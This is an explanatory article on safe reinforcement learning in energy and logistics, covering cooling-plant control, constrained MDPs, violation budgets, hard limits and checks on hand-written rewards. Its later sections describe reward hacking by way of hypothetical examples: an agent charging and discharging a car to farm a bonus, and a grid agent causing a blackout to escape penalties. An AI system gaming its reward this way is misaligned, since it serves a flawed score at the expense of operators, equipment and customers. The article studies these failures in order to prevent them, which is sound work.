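# Safe reinforcement learning in energy and logistics: constraints, rewards and verification

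## Reinforcement-learning agents as controllers and planners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score that follows each one. The agent observes a situation, acts and observes the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. In energy and logistics, researchers apply the method to operations that need frequent decisions, such as cooling plants, microgrids (small local power networks), transmission grids, warehouses and supply chains.

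In these settings, a bad decision can overheat a server hall, overload a power line until it trips, or leave a shop without stock. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep an agent within acceptable limits while it learns and once it is in control. Much of the evidence comes from simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that in data-centre cooling, evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

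### A cooling plant as a decision problem

Many large buildings get their cooling from a chiller plant. Chillers, which are big refrigeration machines, cool water that pumps send around the building. The water picks up heat from the air, and the chillers pass that heat to a second loop of water, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These plants are a convenient example for introducing the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

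The *state* is the information on which the agent acts. Every five minutes the agent received 50 readings, including temperatures, water flows and which machines were running. The team had picked these from 176 available measurements. An *action* is a choice the agent can make. At one site it had 12 values, including a water temperature for each of three chillers (40–52 °F, or about 4–11 °C), the flow of water to the towers, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The *reward* is the score for a single step, here the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) gave a reward of −50.

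A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from the state. It is usually a neural network that takes the readings as input and outputs the action. Luo and colleagues instead used a group of ten networks to predict the energy use of up to 100,000 candidate actions. The program normally chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty, from those predicted to keep the plant within its limits.

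The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as a day, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The sum matters because actions have delayed effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant will use 50 kWh in each of the next three steps if the agent leaves the cooling towers' settings unchanged. If it sets a lower water temperature for the towers, their fans work harder at once and the chillers work less afterwards, so the plant uses 54, then 46, then 45 kWh. The return is −150 with the settings unchanged and −145 with colder water. An agent that counted only the next five-minute step would leave the settings unchanged, which is the worse choice. The real agent often set the tower water colder than the building's old rules did, which used more energy in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

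*Discounting* gives later rewards less weight. The training algorithm multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead keeps 89% of its weight and a reward one day ahead keeps about 6%. The choice of γ can change which action is best. With γ = 0.5, the invented example above gives −87.5 for leaving the towers alone and −88.25 for colder water, so leaving the towers alone becomes the better action. A low discount factor can make an agent overlook harm that builds up slowly, such as heat accumulating in a building over an afternoon.

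Luo and colleagues had their networks predict average power over a fixed window instead of using discounting, partly because facility managers found a window easier to understand. The window was only 15 minutes long, but the decision to stop a chiller depended on cooling demand over the next two hours, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once in that time without risking damage. The team therefore used a hand-written rule for that decision instead of the learned part of the system.

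Together these elements form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

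E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, such as the weather and the number of people in the building. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and earlier history adds nothing. Real plants meet it only roughly. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sensors rarely show the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe, so two moments with identical readings can lead to different results. The formula also contains no limits on temperature or pressure, which engineers have to add as separate constraints or fold into the reward.

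### What the agent controls and what it replaces

In a cooling plant, an agent can use *setpoint control*, in which it chooses a target value, such as 44 °F for the water leaving a chiller, and an existing controller adjusts the valves or motors to reach it. Luo and colleagues' agent sent its setpoints and on/off commands to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment. In logistics, the actions are planning decisions, such as how many units of each product to order every week or which orders and vehicles get priority in a warehouse. The state holds stock levels, goods in transit and open orders, and the reward might be sales income minus the costs of storage and unmet demand.

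Conventional control comes in three main forms, which often run together in one plant.

- **Fixed rules** tie an action to a condition or a time of day: start a second chiller above a certain load, or reorder when stock falls below a certain level. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe a hotel whose chillers, pumps and towers followed static schedules and preset temperatures whatever the actual load, which wasted energy in mild weather. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)
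- **PID loops** (proportional–integral–derivative) hold one measured quantity at its setpoint. With e as the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt, so it responds to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the speed at which the gap changes.
- **Model predictive control** (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to work out the best sequence of actions over the coming hours, carries out only the first, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

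When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated room and lowered the outdoor temperature by 3 °C, a PID controller with only the proportional term settled a third of a degree away from its target. Adding the integral term removed the error. Neither version can choose the target, and a learning agent is most useful for making that choice. MPC can also choose the target, but someone has to build and maintain a detailed physical model for every building, which is one reason Luo and colleagues give for preferring reinforcement learning. The two approaches can be combined. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) presents an agent for a four-chiller plant at an Australian university that plans with a 24-hour forecast and carries out only the first action, as MPC does.

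An agent therefore often leaves part of the existing control system in place. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements: the agent adjusts the constants of a PID loop, replaces the loop, works in combination with MPC, or supplies the loop with setpoints and schedules. An agent that only supplies setpoints replaces the supervisory rules but leaves the loop running, which limits the damage a poor policy can do. A poorly chosen water temperature within the permitted 40 to 52 °F may waste energy or leave rooms too warm, whereas an agent that controlled a valve directly would also have to keep the loop stable from moment to moment.

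### Learning in a simulator or from logs

A training algorithm can learn that an action is better than the usual one only if its data include that action and its result. The agent must therefore at some point try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. On a working plant, exploration may overheat a building or wear out a compressor through repeated starts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that a real system has no separate training environment, so an agent that learns there has to perform reasonably well and act safely from the start. Learning is also slow, because a real plant produces little data each day. The plant in Luo and colleagues' study produced about 300 data points a day, and at one step every five minutes, a million steps would take nine and a half years.

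Most developers therefore train agents in a *simulator*, a software model of the plant, where mistakes do no damage and many copies can run at once. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulated test environment for liquid-cooled data centres because testing new control strategies on a live supercomputer would be infeasible and too expensive. But accurate simulators are hard to build. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly, and Luo and colleagues had no simulator good enough to use.

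The alternative is to train the agent on the previous controller's logs, which adds no risk to the plant. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues on a policy trained this way that ran in a production data centre. But logs cover only what the old controller did. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the building rules were fully deterministic, and many settings hardly changed in the historical data. Networks trained on these data often predicted energy use from the state alone, without using the actions. Such predictions can be accurate but are useless for choosing an action, because they are the same for every candidate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that logs also contain very few safety violations, so an agent can learn little from them about where the dangerous region begins.

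Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on new data from the plant. In 5% of decisions, roughly 14 a day, the agent tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, chosen from those it expected to stay within the limits. The networks learned some relationships correctly only after the team discarded the old controller's logs, which were about ten times larger than the agent's own data, and trained on the agent's data instead.

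Two training algorithms recur throughout this field. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), improves a policy in small steps by removing the incentive for any single update to change it too much. It gathers a new batch of data with the current policy in every round (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024), so in practice it needs a simulator. Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), can learn from data that earlier policies collected, and it trains the agent to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as possible.

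### Three sources of unsafe behaviour

An agent can behave unsafely because its objective was wrong, its training went badly, or the real plant differs from the simulator. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, divides safety problems more coarsely into specification problems, in which the reward differs from what the designer wants, and robustness problems, in which the reward is right but the agent may still fail. For a physical plant, it helps to separate robustness problems caused by poor training from those caused by an inaccurate simulator, because they need different remedies.

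The cooling plant shows how easily an objective can be wrong. If the reward is the negative of energy use, the highest possible return is zero, and the agent can reach it by switching the whole plant off. Luo and colleagues ruled this out with 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The list was hard to draw up because facility managers could recognise unacceptable situations when they saw them but had never had to write them all down in advance. Further training does not correct a wrong objective, and it may make the agent better at exploiting the mistake. Engineers prevent this before training by sorting the safety requirements, writing the reward (or deriving it from people's preferences) and checking it.

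A policy can also fall short of a correct objective, as with the networks that ignored their actions. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this fault. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with a known relationship. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. Several later steps deal with poor training. Some training methods take violations into account as the policy learns. A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a limit. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a policy has a specified property for every state in a given set.

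The third source is what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, which *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) defines as the difference in dynamics between simulation and reality. A similar gap appears when an agent learns from the real plant and the plant then changes. Scale and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months, and cleaning restores it at once. Sensors also drift. Luo and colleagues report a case where a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F over the limit until the agent adapted. To find such failures, engineers estimate how often a policy breaks its limits in varied simulations and in logs. They then run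 trials on the real plant with a *fallback controller*, a trusted conventional controller that can take over.

A flawed objective, poor training and an inaccurate simulator can all produce the same symptom, such as rooms overheating one afternoon. To find the cause, engineers can compare what happened with the agent's return. A high return while the rooms were too hot suggests a flawed objective. A low return in both the simulator and the plant suggests poor training. If the policy keeps the simulated rooms cool but the real ones overheat, the simulator is the more likely cause.

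## Sorting safety requirements into rewards, budgets and hard limits

Operators usually state their rules in ordinary sentences, such as "keep the supply water at or below 45 °F", "do not restart a chiller too soon" or "charge customers' cars on time". A training algorithm needs numbers, so an engineer must turn each sentence into a measured quantity, a bound and a period over which the bound applies. Luo and colleagues stored every rule for their cooling plants as an inequality. Some were short, such as a chiller setpoint of at most 42 °F. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and others values that the facility manager could adjust.

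The engineer must then decide how much a breach matters. A rule can go into the reward, so that the agent loses points for each breach. It can have a *violation budget*, which caps the breaches a policy may cause on average, or it can be a *hard limit*, which must hold at every time step. The same rule leads to different behaviour depending on which option the engineer chooses.

### A penalty and a budget applied to two policies

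Suppose a plant has two possible policies. The cautious policy earns 100 a day and never breaks a temperature limit. The aggressive policy earns 130 a day but breaks the limit four times a day. The manager would accept one violation a day.

If the reward includes a penalty of λ per violation, the cautious policy scores 100 and the aggressive one 130 − 4λ. The two scores are equal at λ = 7.5. The agent runs the aggressive policy every day if λ is lower than that, and the cautious policy every day if it is higher. A tiny change in λ around 7.5 therefore moves the plant from four violations a day to none, and no value of λ makes the agent target the one violation that the manager would accept.

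A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) contains that tolerance as a number. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a *constraint cost* c(s, a), which measures violations separately from the reward, and a violation budget d. The aim is still to maximise the expected return, but now subject to

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c c(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

where γ_c is a discount factor for the cost. A plant with several rules can have a separate cost and budget for each. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement, partly because the constraint has the same mathematical structure as the return.

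In the example, the agent can run the aggressive policy on a randomly chosen share p of days. On average, it then causes 4p violations and earns 100 + 30p a day. With a budget of one violation a day on average, the best choice is p = 1/4, which earns 107.5. The plant meets this budget with no violations on three-quarters of days and four violations on each of the rest.

This is a common effect of limits on averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates it with a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses to go left or right. Each left turn earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. If expected damage is limited to c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. When c = 5, this probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes do more than five units of damage. The best policy that stays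 within five units in every episode turns left exactly five times and earns the same average return.

What a budget means also depends on what the cost measures. If c is 1 whenever the supply water is too warm, one degree over the limit counts as much as ten. The cost can instead measure the size of the breach. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a voltage-control study whose cost at each point of the network was max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0), where v is the voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. A voltage 7% above nominal has a cost of 0.02, and one within 5% of nominal has a cost of zero.

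Discounting can weaken a budget without anyone noticing. With γ_c = 0.99 and five-minute steps, 12 violations in the last hour of the day add up to about 0.7, which fits within a budget of 1. An engineer can count violations equally by setting γ_c to 1 and fixing the episode length.

### Limits on bad days and on single steps

A *chance constraint* requires that the probability of at least one violation during an episode be no more than some small number δ. It doesn't limit how severe the violations are, so in an episode with a violation the agent may break the limit many times or by a wide margin.

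*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) constraints limit the severity of losses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines them as caps on the expected loss in the worst α% of cases. In one of its examples, a stock-holding policy can meet a limit on average stock-outs and still leave shelves empty during rare surges in demand. A CVaR constraint applies to those surges. Shortages can still happen, but the average loss across the worst cases must stay below the cap.

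Stricter forms constrain each episode or step instead of the average. An *almost-sure* budget requires each episode's cost to stay within d with probability 1, so the agent may use up the allowance each day but never exceed it. A per-step limit requires c(sₜ, aₜ) to stay below a bound that may change over time. The table applies these forms to the two policies, assuming that the agent picks one policy for the whole day.

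| Requirement | Largest share of aggressive days | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 violation a day on average | 25% | 107.50 |
| Any violation on at most 10% of days | 10% | 103.00 |
| At most 1 violation on average over the worst 10% of days | 2.5% | 100.75 |
| At most 1 violation on every day | 0% | 100.00 |
| No violation at any step | 0% | 100.00 |

Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations usually give more safety and less reward. Algorithms for cumulative budgets are typically designed to meet them only once training has finished, while algorithms for limits at every step are usually designed to meet them during training too. This difference matters mainly when training takes place on a working plant rather than in a simulator.

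Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most researchers replace them with something easier, usually a limit on the expected number of violations. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than this number, so a budget of 0.1 expected violations guarantees that at most 10% of days have any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost. In an episode of T + 1 steps, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero ensures the chance constraint, apart from a small error from discounting. The substitute can be much stricter than the original constraint. In the example, a budget of 0.1 allows aggressive days only 2.5% of the time, compared with 10% under the chance constraint.

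An almost-sure budget is easier to handle if the agent can see how much of it remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that the total cost stays within d exactly when the cost of each step is no larger than the remaining budget. Adding the remaining budget to the state therefore turns a limit on the whole day into a limit on each step. It can also prevent the days with four violations in the two-policy example. If earnings and violations build up evenly and the agent can switch policies at any time, it can run aggressively until the first violation and cautiously afterwards. It then earns 107.5 with exactly one violation every day, which matches the earlier average.

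### Commands and sensor readings

An agent fully controls only its own commands, so Luo and colleagues divided their rules into *action constraints*, which limit the commands, and *observation constraints*, which limit future sensor readings. An action constraint, such as a chiller setpoint of at most 42 °F, is certain to hold if the program never proposes a command that violates it.

A rule that the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes is an observation constraint. Whether it holds depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the behaviour of the machines as well as on the command. The program can only predict the outcome. For each candidate action, the team's ten networks also predicted the highest reading, and the agent kept the action if

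average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation across the networks and α was 1. Suppose the networks predict a peak of 44.6 °F on average with a spread of 0.5 °F. The sum is 45.1 °F, so the agent discards the action although its expected result is acceptable. The margin makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out, because all ten networks may be wrong in the same direction.

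Power grids have the same division. Su and colleagues say that keeping generator or battery commands within bounds is straightforward, and that the main difficulty in training is keeping the resulting voltages and line flows safe. They add that even an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee may break a limit on a real grid, because the model behind the guarantee differs from the system. Calling a rule a hard limit specifies how strictly it should hold, but designers still have to show separately that the agent can keep it.

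Too many hard limits can leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, one rule might require a setpoint of at most 44 °F at high load, while another allows a change of only 1 °F per step. If the setpoint is 47 °F when the load rises, no command satisfies both rules. When Luo and colleagues met such conflicts, the plant returned to its old controller. They also found that the old controller sometimes took useful actions that the agent's constraints ruled out, and they relaxed those constraints with the help of cooling engineers.

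### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules, such as the limit of one switch per chiller in two hours, cannot be checked from present readings, because current temperatures and flows do not show when a chiller last switched. A cost c(s, a) that depends only on the present state and action cannot express such rules.

The remedy is to add a timer for each chiller to the state. With five-minute steps, the timer counts from 0 to 24 and returns to 0 whenever the chiller switches. While the timer is below 24, the program removes the on/off command from the list of candidates. Three chillers need only three extra numbers. The timers turn the history-dependent rule into an ordinary action constraint that the program can guarantee is met.

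That guarantee makes the rule on water temperature harder to keep, because a stopped chiller stays off even if the afternoon turns out hotter than forecast. Rules that depend on a longer history are even harder to handle. For example, the operators wanted to balance running hours, so the order in which the chillers started could change only every few weeks, and Luo and colleagues left that decision out of the agent's control.

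For more complicated sequences, engineers can write rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "at the next step" (○). The rule that a chiller must run for at least two steps after it starts becomes

□( start → ○ on ∧ ○○ on )

which reads: always, if the chiller starts, it is on at the next step and at the step after that. Software translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine with a finite number of states, such as "free to stop", "two steps left", "one step left" and "rule broken". The automaton's current state joins the readings in the agent's state and does the same work as a hand-built timer.

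*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses this translation to train robots. It divides each formula into a *safety* part, something that must never happen, and a *liveness* part, something that must eventually happen. In a plant, a liveness rule might require the agent to eventually recharge the battery after an outage. A budget on violations works well for safety rules but poorly for liveness rules, because an agent can stay within any limit on harmful events by doing nothing.

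The same method uses a version of temporal logic that gives each rule a numerical margin, positive while the rule holds and negative when it fails. For an upper limit of 45 °F, readings of 43, 44.5 and 44 °F have a smallest margin of 0.5 °F. Manganaris and colleagues constrain this smallest margin instead of a sum of costs, because a hard limit must never be broken, and predicting whether the agent will break it is easier to learn than predicting a long sum. However, their constraint applies to an average over episodes. If each episode is a day, three days with a margin of +1 and one with −2 average +0.25, which satisfies the constraint even though the agent broke the limit on one day. An engineer would therefore also need to check individual episodes before treating the constraint as a hard limit.

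### What a single reward can express

The alternative to all these forms is to put everything into one reward. This is not always possible with a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the present state and action or the resulting transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of sequences of events. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

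Their argument also applies to a plant with two chillers, A and B. The manager wants the same chiller to run in the morning and in the evening, but does not care which. The designer assigns rewards a₁ and b₁ for using A or B in the morning, and a₂ and b₂ for the evening. The acceptable plans score a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, and the unacceptable ones score a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. The problem disappears if the state records which chiller ran in the morning.

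Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if none does, but it needs a complete model of a finite environment, which the operator of a real plant seldom has. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward copied from one building to another may fail.

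Some of the counterexamples are open to dispute. In one, the only acceptable policy differs from a forbidden one only in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and on that interpretation neither policy can be preferred to the other. The chiller example avoids this problem because each of its four plans produces a different outcome for the day.

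*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a task with several objectives can be replaced by a task with one reward that ranks all policies in the same order only if the original task amounts to a weighted sum of its objectives. A budget, which requires maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, does not meet this condition except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets. The two-policy example shows why. For any penalty λ, the mixed policy scores three quarters of the cautious score plus one quarter of the aggressive score. A weighted average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so no penalty makes the mixed policy the single best choice.

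The same paper proves a related limit for attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can turn returns into a risk-averse scale for every possible sequence of events, because whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on what the agent has already gained. For a plant, this means a fixed penalty per step cannot make four violations in one day count for more than one violation on each of four days, unless the state includes the number of violations so far that day.

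Skalse and Abate also discuss rules about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. "Always be able to meet demand if one chiller fails" is a similar rule. A designer who knows the plant exactly can list the states that satisfy the rule and write a matching reward, but no single reward expresses the rule across all plants. The list therefore goes out of date when a chiller loses capacity.

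### The case for penalties and the case for constraints

Penalties can still be useful despite these results. Skalse and Abate point out that any single deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal under some Markov reward. In the two-policy example, a manager who wants no violations can get the cautious policy with any penalty above 7.5. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. The impossibility results concern that ranking.

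Penalties suit requirements where a breach has a real price. If a network operator charges a fixed fee for each late delivery of power, that fee belongs in the reward, and the agent should pay it whenever the alternative costs more. Most safety rules have no such price. Luo and colleagues knew that small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants.

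A fixed penalty can also permit more violations when other parts of the reward change. Suppose the engineer sets λ to 10 and obtains the cautious policy. Energy prices then rise, and the aggressive policy earns 150 a day instead of 130. The break-even penalty is now 50/4 = 12.5, so a retrained agent switches to four violations a day although nobody changed the safety rule. With a budget of 1, the retrained agent still causes one violation a day on average. The budget fixes the average number of violations, while the penalty needed to meet it can change. If the engineer knows how much stress the equipment tolerates, they can set that limit directly as a budget.

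Someone still has to choose the budget, and an agent will use all of it whenever violations increase its reward. Su and colleagues observe that it is often hard to enforce the physical limits of a grid with penalties. But the common training method for budgets adjusts the penalty weight as the agent learns, and they class it among methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. In the example, that method would move λ towards 7.5, where every mixture of the two policies scores exactly 100, so the weight alone does not determine how often the agent is aggressive. Neither a penalty nor an average budget is suitable for a limit if a single breach could wreck a machine.

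### Six rules sorted

A sensible first step is to find the rules that nobody would accept breaking and make them hard limits, on commands wherever possible. Rules that can be broken up to a tolerable number or amount get a budget, with a chance or CVaR constraint if bad days matter more than the average. Only breaches with a real price, and preferences without a clear limit, go into the reward. The table applies this order to three rules from the plants of Luo and colleagues and three kinds of grid rule that Su and colleagues discuss.

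| Rule | Where it goes | What the engineer can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoints stay between 40 and 52 °F | Hard limit on the action | Certain, because the agent chooses only within the range |
| A chiller switches at most once in two hours | Hard limit on the action, with a timer in the state | Certain, but the agent must judge demand two hours ahead |
| Supply water stays at or below 45 °F | Limit on future readings, with a safety margin | A prediction, which can be wrong |
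| A grid battery's charge stays within its capacity | Hard limit at every step | Close to certain if the charge reading is accurate, because the next charge follows from the charging command |
| A power line exceeds its rating only briefly | Violation budget for the overload, with a hard limit at a higher load | An average for the budget, and for the hard limit only what the grid model supports |
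| Drivers are satisfied with the charging of their cars | Reward | No fixed level, because the agent weighs satisfaction against cost |

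## Writing a reward by hand and checking it before training

Whatever an engineer does not turn into a hard limit or a budget has to go into the reward. For a heated building the result is often a weighted sum:

reward = −(energy used) − w × (degrees outside the comfort range)

The training algorithm maximises only the total of this formula. If the formula differs from what the operator wants, the agent may learn *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that raises the written reward, or *proxy reward*, while doing worse at what the designer wanted. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that using this term means blaming an agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

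The same paper sets out eight checks for finding such flaws. Knox and colleagues applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten of these in detail, but the checks suit any reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Most of the eight checks need only the reward formula and some arithmetic, but the fourth requires examining a trained policy. The examples in the table come from energy systems.

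| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a method as well as for an outcome | A bonus for charging cars while the sun shines |
| 2. Wrong order of preference | The formula gives a higher score to events that everyone considers worse | A blackout scores higher than a day of congested lines |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The weights justify a risk that people would refuse | One blackout per 100 hours in exchange for saved fuel |
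| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained agent keeps doing something unwanted that earns reward | Charging and discharging the same car to collect a bonus |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome that matters is not in the formula | Engine wear from starting a generator |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | A peak-demand fee inside the electricity bill and again as a separate term |
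| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the formula until the agent behaves well | A comfort weight tuned with one algorithm |
| 8. Incomplete description | The documentation omits the discount factor, the step length or the rule for ending an episode | A penalty "per step" with no step length |

### Paying for a method instead of an outcome

When an agent manages a car park with electric-vehicle chargers, drivers become dissatisfied only when they leave with too little charge, so the training algorithm must work out which of many earlier decisions caused the shortfall. *Agent-Based Decentralized Energy Management of EV Charging Station with Solar Photovoltaics* (2025) adds a penalty while the car is still charging. If the average power the car needs to finish on time exceeds a threshold, such as 80% of the charger's maximum, and the car is charging at less than the power it needs, the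 agent's reward falls by the difference.

Suppose a car needs 20 kWh in two hours from an 11 kW charger. The required average of 10 kW is above the 8.8 kW threshold, so the agent loses 10 points if it pauses for ten minutes to relieve an overloaded cable. The car could still finish on time by charging at 10.9 kW afterwards. The guidance penalises this harmless pause because it measures how the agent charges the car, while the driver cares only about the charge at departure.

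Designers call such guidance *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers and possibly in two more. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They examined eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight described its shaping terms separately from its true reward.

Energy researchers do the same. *Solar Power driven EV Charging Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewards charging while solar panels are producing, and also rewards charging at the driver's usual times. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) rewards a grid controller for taking no action. These habits are sensible on most days, but on an unusual day they can conflict with the desired outcome.

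There is a safe way to give guidance. The designer picks a function Φ(s), the *potential*, that estimates how promising each state is, and adds to the reward at every step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the potential. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses it to lead a simulated robot towards dirt that it would rarely find by chance.

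The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Over an episode, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

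In the charging example, let Φ be minus the energy the car still needs, with γ = 1. A car that arrives needing 20 kWh starts at Φ = −20. One policy delivers all 20 kWh and collects 20 points on the way. Another delivers 16 kWh and collects 16 points, then 4 more when the car leaves, because the potential jumps from −4 to zero. Both total 20, so although shaping gives the agent feedback on its progress at each step, the penalty for an undercharged car must come from the true reward.

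With a plain bonus of one point per kWh charged, an agent that can also draw power back out of the car can earn 5 points each time it charges 5 kWh and discharges them again. Under the potential, by contrast, charging earns 5 points and discharging loses 5. Knox and colleagues describe such loops as a common loophole in the wider literature, where agents repeatedly collect a reward for progress and never reach the goal.

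A designer can also defend a shaped reward with an argument specific to that reward. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) starts from a score of +1 or −1 that depends only on whether the grid keeps running. It then adds a term that discourages overloaded lines and argues that a solution under the new reward is also a solution under the old one. If no such argument exists, the documentation should at least say so. *HetGPS* (2026), which trains agents to charge electric vehicles, states that its term for having cars ready is part of the task the agent optimises, not potential-based shaping.

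### Comparing pairs of outcomes

People find it hard to assign consistent scores to events but can often say which of two is better. For the second check, the designer therefore picks two sequences of events, one clearly better than the other, calculates the return of each by hand and sees whether the better one scores higher.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards they studied in detail, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return. For example, if a reward gives one point per metre and subtracts 100 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 400, while the parked car scores zero.

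In power grid simulations, a blackout usually ends the episode, so an agent can avoid further penalties by causing one. Suppose the agent loses 5 points per step for congested lines and 200 steps remain. It would lose 1,000 points by keeping the grid running, so if the blackout penalty is only 500, it scores higher by causing a blackout immediately. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that heavy penalties carry this risk, so it uses a reward that is positive on most steps and never strongly negative.

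The same comparison also shows which reward terms stop changing as conditions worsen. *PIRS* (2026), a study of building control, includes for comparison a deliberately simple comfort score of max(0, 1 − |T − 21|/5), where T is the room temperature in °C. A room scores zero at both 26 °C and 35 °C, so once it reaches 26 °C, the agent earns nothing for preventing a further rise.

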